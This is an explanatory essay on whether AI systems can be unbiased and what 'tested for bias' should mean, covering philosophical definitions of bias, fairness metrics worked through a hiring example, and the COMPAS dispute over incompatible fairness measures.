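# Whether an AI system can be unbiased, and what a standard of "tested for bias" should require

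## What bias means and how it is measured

Employers use software that learns from data to sort job applications, lenders use it to set credit limits, and hospitals use it to help read scans. Chatbots built with similar methods answer questions about politics and law. A bias in such a system is a systematic departure from some norm, such as accuracy or the equal treatment of men and women. Concern about bias predates this software. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers proposed several mathematical definitions of a fair test, but the debate had largely faded by the end of the 1970s without agreement on which to prefer. It revived around 2016, with reports of racial bias in programs that predict whether an offender will commit another crime.

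People often ask for unbiased AI, and sellers often reply that they have tested their product for bias. This raises the question of whether any AI system can be unbiased and, if none can, what the claim "tested for bias" should commit a seller to.

### Departure from a norm

In everyday English, "bias" is usually a criticism. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) uses the word in an older, more neutral sense, to mean any deviation from a standard. An estimate can deviate from the true figure for a population, a judgment from a moral norm, or a decision from the law. Each standard defines its own type of bias, so a system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

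In their healthcare example, a program helps decide who receives care. Its decisions will affect people's future health, so its designers may not want it to carry forward a morally bad state of affairs from the existing records. They could deliberately alter the training data to show the distribution they think is right. This would make the program biased relative to the actual population but unbiased relative to the moral norm. A claim that the program "is biased" can therefore be checked only if it specifies the standard of comparison.

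A statistical gap does not by itself show that anyone has broken a moral norm. When Danks and London wrote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers in the United States and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are far from women's share of the population. Whether either gap is also a moral bias depends on how it arose and on what a fair distribution of these jobs would look like. The history of workplace discrimination against women gives some reason to be more suspicious of the first gap than of the second, but it does not settle either case.

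Defining bias as "deviation from a standard" is probably too broad. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, point out that this would make every crime a bias, since crimes deviate from the standard of lawful behaviour, and an athlete's failed tryout a bias too. They prefer the account that the philosopher Thomas Kelly gives in *Bias* (2022). Kelly starts from something close to the broad definition, but adds that the deviation must be systematic and the norm genuine. He then observes that in typical cases the norm also requires some kind of symmetry. A fair coin is symmetrical between heads and tails, a fair referee between the two teams, and a fair admissions policy between equally qualified applicants of different ethnicities. On this view, bias is a departure from such symmetry, in which like cases are not treated alike.

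The word "like" is the difficult one there. A college that prefers better-qualified applicants treats people differently without being biased, because their qualifications are relevant to the decision. Some official definitions leave out relevance. The International Organization for Standardization defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. Read literally, that covers any recruitment tool that prefers qualified applicants to unqualified ones.

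Kelly's account has its own awkward cases. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes an imaginary basketball referee who penalises the attacker whenever a defender commits a foul by stepping sideways into the attacker's path. The referee makes this mistake equally often for both teams. The referee systematically departs from the rules of basketball, so is biased by Kelly's definition. The reviewer thinks this is plainly wrong, because the referee is merely incompetent. But the dispute seems to disappear once the norm is stated, since the referee is even-handed between the two teams but not between attackers and defenders.

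Philosophers also disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) presents Kelly's view alongside a functional account that she has helped to develop. On the functional account, a bias is whatever guides a mind or a machine to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, which usually helps. Kelly himself allows a neutral sense of "bias", as in a biased coin. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against positing this neutral sense. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), defends it and also denies that many typical biases are responses to inconclusive evidence.

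A product tester can mostly leave this argument to philosophers, as long as they judge separately whether the system departs from a stated norm and whether that departure is objectionable. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice*, illustrate the distinction with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses the die in a game cheats the other players. But if a teacher has promised pupils better grades for rolling sixes by any method they can devise, they can use an identical die without cheating anyone.

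### What makes a bias objectionable

Waters and Honenberger give three reasons for objecting to a bias. The first is error, meaning the system represents something less accurately than it should. They describe a transcription program originally trained for court work. When it gets a word wrong, it often writes a legal term instead. A user could object to this lean toward legal terms even if the mistakes affected every speaker equally.

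The second is unfair inequality between people or groups, which is what most people mean by racial or gender bias. The same statistical difference between groups can be acceptable in one case and unfair in another. Waters and Honenberger accept a model of prostate cancer risk that raises more false alarms for men than for women, and think it needs no action, but they do not accept a model of reoffending that raises more false alarms for African Americans than for white Americans. They may be a little quick to accept the cancer model, since a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy, but that is a problem of error rather than of unfairness between the sexes.

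A bias can also be objectionable because the system, or the people around it, departed from a sound procedure. One of the paper's examples is nurses who trust a diagnostic machine more than its record warrants. Such faults may not show up in the results. In an example from Public Discourse (2023), a pollster samples only one city, which by luck mirrors the population of the United States, so the biased method gives an accurate result. An audit of the result alone would pass this pollster, whose next poll will probably be wrong.

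A single bias can be objectionable for more than one reason. Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity whose rule is to rank requests for emergency help by severity of need, and then by distance from its stores. A review finds that staff have been sending requests from certain places straight to the bottom of the list. They have broken the charity's procedure and have also treated equally needy people unequally. Identifying which objection applies is still useful because the remedies differ. Inaccurate records call for better data, while an unfair but accurate pattern may call for a different decision rule. The scheme does not decide cases by itself, as its inventors acknowledge, because some error is unavoidable and a system's other benefits can outweigh it.

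### A worked example: screening job applicants

Unequal treatment is the objection that testers most often try to measure. A hypothetical recruitment tool shows how they do it. The tool scores every applicant and selects those above a cut-off for interview. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B are qualified for the job. The tool selects 500 people from group A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from group B, of whom 160 are qualified.

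| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Selected | 500 | 200 |
| Selected and qualified | 400 | 160 |
| Selected but unqualified | 100 | 40 |
| Base rate (qualified ÷ applicants) | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate (selected ÷ applicants) | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate (selected and qualified ÷ all qualified) | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
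| False positive rate (selected but unqualified ÷ all unqualified) | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| Precision (selected and qualified ÷ all selected) | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the property the tool is meant to detect. It describes the applicants, while the other four percentages describe the tool's decisions about them. Each of those four can serve as a fairness measure, meaning a quantity that a tester compares between groups. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. The true positive rate is the same share among qualified members only, and the false positive rate is the share among unqualified members. Precision is the share of the group's selected members who are qualified.

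Three standards of equal treatment follow from these measures.

**Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates across groups. The tool fails this test because an applicant from group A is two and a half times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

**Equal error rates** require the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same across groups. The tool fails this standard. Qualified people have an 80% chance of selection in either group, but unqualified people have a 20% chance in group A and a 5% chance in group B. Some testers require only equal true positive rates, a weaker standard called equal opportunity, which the tool meets.

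**Equal precision** requires that the people selected from each group be equally likely to be qualified. The tool passes because four in five of the people it selects are qualified in both A and B.

The tool is biased if the standard is equal selection, unbiased if it is equal precision, and partly biased if it is equal error rates. None of these results comes from a counting error. As long as the two groups have different base rates, no adjustment could make the tool meet all three standards at once.

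Waters and Honenberger sort fairness measures into three families along the same lines, under the technical names independence (equal selection), separation (equal error rates) and sufficiency (equal predictive power). In its full form, sufficiency requires both equal precision and that rejected people be equally likely to be qualified in each group. The tool fails the second requirement, because 100 of the 500 people it rejects from group A are qualified (20%), compared with 40 of the 800 it rejects from group B (5%).

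They also suggest uses for each family. Equal selection suits benefits that should not depend on the recipient's features, such as stimulus payments to every citizen in a recession. Equal error rates suit decisions in which a particular mistake does serious damage, such as wrongly refusing a loan or release before trial. Equal predictive power suits advertising and recommendations, where accuracy is the main aim and mistakes do little harm. This is reasonable as a first guide, but hiring does not fit any one of the three, because the employer wants accuracy and a wrongful rejection can seriously harm the applicant.

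A tester then has to express the gap between the groups as a single number, the disparity, which can be a difference or a ratio. The selection rates, 50% and 20%, differ by 30 percentage points and have a ratio of 0.4. The false positive rates differ by only 15 points, but the larger is four times the smaller. Choosing a difference or a ratio can change whether a system passes, especially when the rates are low. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one point, but one is double the other. A test also needs a limit, the largest acceptable disparity. This limit is separate from the cut-off, which is the score an applicant must beat.

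Testers should also state which group a difference in error rates harms. In recruitment, a false positive benefits the applicant, so the higher false positive rate in group A is an advantage to that group. In a program that predicts reoffending, a false positive wrongly marks someone as dangerous, so a higher rate harms the group that has it.

Every percentage in the table except the selection rate depends on knowing who is really qualified. Testers judge this by a reference outcome, such as an expert's assessment or later job performance, which can itself be biased. Suppose the assessors underrated group B, and 300 of its members were qualified instead of 200. If the tool rejected all 100 of the people the assessors overlooked, its true positive rate for group B is 160 out of 300, or 53%. If the 40 people it seemed to select by mistake were all qualified, the rate is 200 out of 300, or 67%,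 the highest possible. In either case, the tool missed qualified people in group B far more often than in group A, even though the original table showed equal true positive rates for the two groups.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law forbids discrimination based on certain characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity, and people who share one of them form a protected group. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic, as the recruitment tool would if it took ten points off every application from a protected group. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Emory and Grossman explain the corresponding terms in US law, which are disparate treatment, where a decision intentionally disadvantages a protected group, and disparate impact, where a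 neutral-looking practice has discriminatory effects. In an example from Johnson, an evaluator, Dr. R, judges applicants to a graduate programme in mathematics on standardised test scores alone and avoids learning anyone's gender. If women score lower because they have had less access to test preparation, the method still puts them at a disadvantage. A gap in selection rates, like the one between 50% and 20% in the table, can therefore raise a question of indirect discrimination even when the tool has no information about group membership. The answer then depends largely on whether the rule is justified, and so on whether the tool's definition of "qualified" matches what the job requires.

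## Arguments that no AI system can be free of all bias

People who study AI bias mostly agree that nobody can remove it completely. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that it is "not possible to achieve zero risk of bias in an AI system". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 whether anyone can produce an AI system that is not biased, and answered "absolutely not" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

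NIST's claim is about risk, and it allows that a particular system might happen to be unbiased, even if nobody can guarantee it. LeCun's claim rules that out. Four arguments address whether any system can be unbiased. They are based on how machines learn, the values of the people who build them, the lack of a neutral default, and the number of groups a tester would have to check.

### Learning requires a preference among rules

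A program that learns from examples has to make predictions about cases it has not met. The argument from learning goes like this:

1. Any set of examples fits many different rules, which disagree about new cases.
2. A program can predict new cases only if it favours some of these rules over others.
3. Favouring one rule over another that fits the examples equally well is a bias.
4. Therefore every program that predicts new cases is biased.

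The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar argument in 1980. He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing one rule over another besides how well each fits the examples, such as a preference for simple rules or knowledge of the subject. Researchers now call this inductive bias.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the problem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible answers about which kinds are tasty. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. Four possible answers remain, because each of the two untried kinds could be tasty or not. A learner that treats these four answers alike cannot predict whether either untried kind is tasty, since each is tasty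 in two of the answers and not tasty in the other two.

A learner with a preference can make a prediction. One might expect the pattern to continue, and another to reverse. The table gives the share of the two untried kinds that each learner would get wrong.

| The truth about the two untried kinds | Learner that expects "not tasty" for both | Learner that expects "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|
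| Neither is tasty | 0% | 100% |
| Only the first is tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Only the second is tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Both are tasty | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The averages are equal, and would be for any other learner. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, generalise this result. When there are two possible labels, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half on unseen cases, averaged equally over all possible ways of labelling them.

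Wolpert concluded from this that choosing the method that predicts held-back data worst has just as much formal justification as choosing the one that predicts it best. Researchers often do choose the best predictor, after holding back part of their data to compare methods, a practice called cross-validation. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), scientists' preference for cross-validation must correspond to a bias toward particular kinds of problem.

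Wolpert's result depends mainly on the equal weights, which amount to assuming that, however many bowls someone has tasted, the next untried kind is still a fifty-fifty guess. Learning is impossible under that assumption, so no learner beats any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert has given no good reason to make the assumption, and that his critics do not have to disprove it. They accept a weaker result, which does not need equal weights. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. This shows that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, but not that all algorithms are equally good.

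Real data also differ from the data in the theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) compares the two by how far a short program can compress them. Under the equal-weights assumption, almost no dataset compresses much, whereas real datasets compress very well because they are full of regularities. Modern neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, have an inductive bias toward simple patterns, which suits the real data they have to predict.

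The argument's premises are sound, but its conclusion is less worrying than it seems. Waters and Honenberger point out that the argument uses "bias" in a "very limited sense". The program favours some rules over others, which does not mean that it treats people unequally. For example, a recruitment tool could favour simple rules and still be equally accurate for men and women.

Statisticians have another reason to accept some bias. When a method estimates a number, its expected squared error is the square of its bias (the average error) plus its variance (how much the estimate varies from sample to sample), leaving aside noise that no method can remove. A method with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 therefore has an expected squared error of 5, compared with 9 for an unbiased method with a variance of 9. Waters and Honenberger caution that the wrong bias can do more harm than the variance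 it removes, and that a method with less bias and the same variance would be better still.

Inductive biases can hurt people. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* describes the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not considered average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Two decades later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should have, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Here a preference for a simple rule, one dose for everybody, put women at risk. But learning in general does not require this particular simplification, and the trial researchers could have avoided it by looking at the results for women separately.

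### Somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is

The argument from values concerns the people who build a system rather than the mathematics of learning:

1. Somebody must decide what the system predicts, which records count as correct answers, and how much each kind of mistake matters.
2. Data alone cannot settle these decisions, so they depend partly on values.
3. A system built on one set of values is biased toward those values.
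4. Therefore every system is biased.

The argument about mistakes predates machine learning. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. That judgment depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

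The same problem arises in hiring. Suppose a tool estimates the probability *p* that an applicant is qualified. Let *c* be the harm of interviewing an unqualified person and *d* the harm of rejecting a qualified one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *c* for an interview and *p* × *d* for a rejection, so an interview is better whenever *p* is above *c* ÷ (*c* + *d*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a wrongful rejection is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20%. An applicant with a 30% chance of being qualified gets an interview only in the second case, although the data and the estimate are the same in both. The employer has to decide how bad each mistake is, and leaving the cut-off at 50% treats them as equally bad.

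One objection is that the tool could report the 30% and leave the decision to the employer. Rudner considered the equivalent objection for scientists, who might report only how probable a hypothesis is. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, and so has still made a value judgment. He seems to me too quick to equate accepting a probability with accepting the original hypothesis.

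Employers with very different values can all use the same honest estimate, whereas a cut-off builds in one set of values. But the objection does not help developers much. Johnson thinks programs that only update probabilities would have very few uses. Values also enter earlier, through the loss function, the formula that penalises mistakes while the program learns, because a developer has to decide which real harms it should reflect.

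Johnson concludes that machine learning is value-laden even in principle. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, replies that some of the reasoning for this is too hasty. The fact that data leave a gap does not show that social or political values fill it, and textbooks justify many design choices by saying that they make predictions more accurate. But Sterkenburg accepts that putting these ideas into practice inevitably involves other value judgments. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, likewise finds value-laden decisions in all AI applications, and holds the organisations that build and deploy them responsible for the results.

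The argument's weak point is the step from "value-laden" to "biased". An employer who treats a wrongful rejection as four times as bad as a wasted interview has made a value judgment, but may apply it the same way to every applicant. Whether the resulting cut-off disadvantages a group is a separate question, which a tester can answer by counting. The argument does establish that a developer cannot defend a system by saying that the data determined every decision. Rudner's remedy was for scientists to become precise about the value judgments they make, and developers can do the same.

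### There is no neutral picture of a chief executive

An image generator that receives a request for "a CEO" has to show somebody, and that person will have some apparent sex, age and ethnicity. This leads to an argument about defaults:

1. The mix of people that a generator shows either matches the present mix of chief executives or departs from it.
2. Matching it repeats existing inequalities, while departing from it imposes somebody's idea of a better mix.
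3. In either case, the developers have favoured one reasonable view over another.
4. Therefore no generator is unbiased.

Suppose that women are 10% of chief executives in some country. An image generator asked for 100 pictures of chief executives would show 10 women if it matched the current share, and 50 if it aimed for equal numbers. The first result is unbiased if the norm is accuracy about the present, and the second if the norm is equal representation. Even matching the current share requires choosing which country and industry to match, because the share of women may differ between them.

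No answer is neutral, but some are worse than others because they are neither accurate nor equal. For example, a generator that always drew the most typical chief executive would show 100 men in 100 images, when some chief executives are women.

Researchers often choose a norm without saying so. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from four leading venues over ten years. They quote one that measures gender bias in image search by the difference between the numbers of images of each gender. On this measure, a fifty-fifty split is unbiased by definition, whatever the true proportions are. Of the 189 papers, 155 did not define "bias" in words; 61 of these gave only examples and 94 gave only a mathematical measure. A measure lets others repeat the calculation, but it does not explain why a gap is objectionable.

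Ghosh and Wilson give two reasons to doubt that making a system ignore group membership is a neutral way to avoid the choice. They imagine a model that puts older adults and young children at the front of the queue for flu shots. Age is relevant here because these groups are at higher risk, and an age-blind queue would serve them badly. Their other case is a scoring system that Los Angeles County used to assess homeless people's need for housing, which systematically rated white adults as more vulnerable than Black or Latino adults. Deleting race from the records would not necessarily solve this, because race has affected people's opportunities and therefore the other information in their applications.

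The argument has less force where a request has a correct answer. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman and LeCun discuss Google's Gemini, which had produced images of a Black George Washington and of Black Nazi soldiers. A request for a picture of Washington has a correct answer because his appearance is on record, unlike a request for a picture of "a CEO". LeCun grants that some facts are indisputable, and he warns that developers who push a system too far in one direction will make it non-factual.

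His main reason for saying "absolutely not" is that bias is "in the eye of the beholder". Later in the conversation he says, more carefully, that no system will seem unbiased to everyone. That is very likely true, especially of chatbots that answer political questions. But it is a claim about what people will think of a system. Two people who disagree about whether the generator is biased may be applying different norms, and could agree on the count of pictures once they had stated those norms.

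LeCun's solution is for companies to release models that anyone can adapt, so that people can choose among diverse AI systems as they choose among newspapers. This could work well for someone picking a chatbot, but it helps a job applicant much less, because the applicant has no say in which screening tool the employer buys.

### Nobody can test every group

The argument from coverage has a more modest conclusion, which is about what anyone can prove:

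1. A system can treat a combination of groups badly while treating each broad group equally.
2. There are too many combinations for anyone to test them all adequately.
3. Therefore no test can show that a system is free of every disparity.

A tool can pass separate tests for sex and age bias and still be biased against combinations of the two. Suppose 100 younger men, 100 older men, 100 younger women and 100 older women apply for a job, and a tool selects all the younger men and all the older women, and nobody else. It has selected half the men and half the women, and half the younger and half the older applicants. A tester who checked sex and age separately would find no disparity, although the tool rejected every younger woman and every older man. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018.

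The number of subgroups grows very quickly as attributes are combined. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 subgroups, and ten such attributes give more than a million. If a tester had 10,240 people spread evenly across the 1,024 subgroups, each subgroup would have ten people, and one extra selection would change its selection rate by ten percentage points. Real samples are uneven, and some subgroups would probably be empty. More comparisons also produce more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, separate tests of 1,024 subgroups would flag about 51 of them by chance even if the system treated everyone alike.

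In practice, researchers check far fewer groups than this. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 studied gender bias, and 138 of those considered only two genders. Race or ethnicity was covered in 57 papers, age in 39 and religion in 36. Only a few looked at caste, stuttering or lesser-known dialects. Ghosh and Wilson worry that developers will make systems fairer on the attributes that are easy to study and leave other groups no better off.

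This argument is sound, and it is good support for NIST's statement about zero risk. It doesn't support LeCun's claim, because being unable to rule out a disparity is different from having found one. A tester can still rule out large disparities in a short list of groups if each has enough people. But the tester has to publish the list, because "We found no bias" means nothing to readers who don't know which groups were tested.

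### Unbiased by one norm

A lottery comes as close as anything to having no preferences. Suppose an employer uses one to choose 700 of the 2,000 applicants in the earlier hiring example for interview. Everyone has a 35% chance, so apart from luck, the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are the same for every group and subgroup. Nobody needs a test to know this, because it follows from the design.

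Yet the lottery is still biased by another norm, equal precision. On average, half of the people it picks from group A are qualified, compared with a fifth from group B, because those are the groups' base rates. Conflicts of this kind between fairness measures are almost always unavoidable. The lottery is also a poor way to hire, since it finds about 245 qualified people where the recruitment tool found 560.

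So it is reasonable to accept that every system departs from some norm, though this is close to trivial if any norm counts. But it does not follow that every system departs from the same norm. To refute a seller's specific promise, an argument would have to show that every system departs from the norm in that promise. A seller might promise, for example, that the true positive rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points, and none of the four arguments shows that this is impossible. The arguments do count against a seller who promises an "unbiased" product without naming a norm.

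*AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, written by David Moschella for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, accepts that eliminating all bias is impossible and often undesirable. Moschella argues that an AI system only has to be less biased than the available alternatives, which usually means people. He says human experts rely too much on stereotypes and gut feeling, and resist admitting mistakes. He adds that developers can test a system for bias by isolating factors such as race and gender, and have already corrected weaknesses in face recognition with better data.

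This argument has some merit. A tester can submit the same application to a program a thousand times, changing only the name, whereas a human recruiter would probably notice. Employers also have to choose between the program and people, since someone has to read the applications if a program does not.

However, people may not correct a system even when they can. Ghosh and Wilson found that 169 of the 189 papers they examined gave no practical guidance on using the results in real systems, and that biases persisted in widely used products even where researchers had found ways to reduce them. Schwartz and colleagues warn that mistakes in software can also spread further and faster than those of a single recruiter. ITIF claims that AI will usually do better than people, but it supports this with general observations about human judgment and does not measure people and programs on the same decisions.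 An employer who wants to rely on the claim would need that measurement, with the same applicants, reference outcome and fairness measure for both. Even then, a tool could do better than a badly biased recruiter and still discriminate unlawfully.

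## Why fairness measures cannot all be met at once

A hiring lottery gives every group the same chance of selection but fails the standard of equal precision. Tools that predict well also meet some fairness standards while failing others. The best-known example is a dispute that began in 2016 over COMPAS, a program many US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

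### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire that covers matters such as prior arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race. Officials consult the score when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, compared the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records and concluded that the program was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group reoffended.

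Both sets of figures were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, counting any score above 4 as high risk. Her figures imply false positive rates of 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Precision was 59.1% for white defendants and roughly the same for Black defendants. COMPAS was therefore biased by the standard of equal error rates but roughly unbiased by the standard of equal precision.

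The 21-point gap matters if a high score brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Suppose the maximum is 12 months in jail and the minimum is no jail. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would spend about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than white defendants.

A substantial gap remains even at a cut-off of 7, which some critics suggested because they considered 4 too low. Criminal history explains only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge.

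### The equation behind the conflict

Chouldechova traced the conflict to an equation that connects the false positive rate with precision, the true positive rate and the base rate, *p*. It follows from the definitions. Take a group of *n* people:

1. The number who have the property is *p* × *n*. The tool correctly marks a share of them equal to the true positive rate, which makes (true positive rate) × *p* × *n* people.
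2. For every person the tool marks correctly, it marks (1 − precision) ÷ precision people wrongly. At a precision of 80%, for example, that is one wrong for every four right.
3. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people the tool marks wrongly.
4. The false positive rate is that number divided by (1 − *p*) × *n*, the number of people without the property. The *n* cancels out.

The result is:

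false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

In the hiring example, precision and the true positive rate are 80% in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 20%. The false positive rate is therefore 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% in group B. An employer can reduce this gap by changing how many people the tool selects from group B, but this also changes another measure. The table shows two such changes, with group A's results held fixed.

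| | Group A | Group B now | Group B with A's error rates | Group B with A's selection rate, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 500 | 200 | 320 | 500 |
| Selected and qualified | 400 | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% | 40% |

To match group A's error rates in group B, the employer would have to select 160 unqualified people from group B instead of 40, which would cut precision there to 50%. To match group A's selection rate, it would have to select 500 people from group B, which has only 200 qualified members, so precision there could not exceed 40%. The employer could instead cut group A's selection rate to 20% and keep precision at 80% in both groups. But then a qualified person in group A would have a 32% chance of an interview,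 compared with 80% in group B.

The same equation shows that different base rates made most of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates unavoidable. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and true positive rates, these base rates would produce a false positive rate of about 38% for Black defendants, against 23.5% for white defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was higher, at 44.8%, because COMPAS also gave high scores to a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

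Northpointe's COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to bring its false positive rate for Black defendants down to the rate for white defendants at the same precision. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let precision differ between the groups, and shows that even a small difference leaves much more room to balance the error rates. One way to balance them is to use a separate cut-off for each group, but two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which raises the question of direct discrimination.

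### The same conflict in scores

Many tools report a probability rather than a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these. They consider three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% have the property.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the property get the same average score in each group.
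- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the property get the same average score in each group.

Their theorem states that a tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The hiring example shows why. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, which is 500 in group A and 200 in group B. Let *y* be the average score of qualified people and *x* that of unqualified people. The two balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so:

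- Group A: 500*x* + 500*y* = 500
- Group B: 800*x* + 200*y* = 200

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every unqualified person must score 0% and every qualified person 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the base rate as their score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for choosing among applicants.

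Even a recruitment tool that made perfect predictions would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B, so it would fail demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. Replacing the software with people would not help, because the theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment.

These results concern properties that a person either has or lacks. Some decisions have more than two possible outcomes, such as a choice among several credit tiers. For these decisions, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) finds that equal selection and equal error rates can coexist, but only under very specific conditions.

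### Meeting several measures approximately

Few testers insist on exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem: a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. How restrictive this is in practice depends on what counts as "nearly". In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps between groups of up to five percentage points in precision, the false positive rate and the false negative rate (the share of people with the property whom the tool misses). They found many combinations that met all three limits when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20. More combinations did so when base rates were close to 50% and when precision was high.

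The base rates in the hiring example are 30 points apart, which is too far for the tool to pass on all three measures, even if group B's figures may differ from group A's by five points. If group A's figures stay the same, group B's false positive rate has to be at least 15%. The highest it can reach is 7%, with a precision of 75% and a true positive rate of 85%. But if 350 of group B's applicants were qualified instead of 200, the same precision and true positive rate would give a false positive rate of just over 15%, and the tool would pass.

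A more accurate tool could pass even with the original base rates. If precision and the true positive rate were 95% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, less than four points apart. The first rate would still be four times the second, because when precision and the true positive rate are each equal across groups, the ratio of the false positive rates depends only on the base rates. If the limit is on that ratio, making the tool more accurate doesn't help unless it becomes perfect.

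Bell and colleagues also looked for workable combinations in five real datasets, on subjects including school tests in Ukraine, loan defaults in Taiwan and diabetes in Bangladesh. They examined 32 pairings of an outcome with a way of dividing people, such as by sex or race. In 29 of them, some selection of people met all three limits without a loss of precision. This is encouraging but somewhat overstates what a developer could achieve. The search used the true outcomes, which a real tool has to predict, so a developer might not be able to find such a selection in advance. A pairing also counted as a success even if it worked only for a narrow range of selection rates. For diabetes and sex, where the base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, it worked only when the tool selected between 5% and 10% of patients.

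Dividing people by combinations of characteristics makes it harder to meet the fairness measures at once. Bell and colleagues show that when a tester divides people by both sex and race, the largest difference in base rates between groups is at least as big as when the tester uses either one alone.

### The cost in accuracy

Meeting even one fairness measure can make a tool less accurate. When the recruitment tool gives group B the same error rates as group A, it selects 120 more unqualified people for interview but the same number of qualified ones, so its overall precision drops from 80% to 68%.

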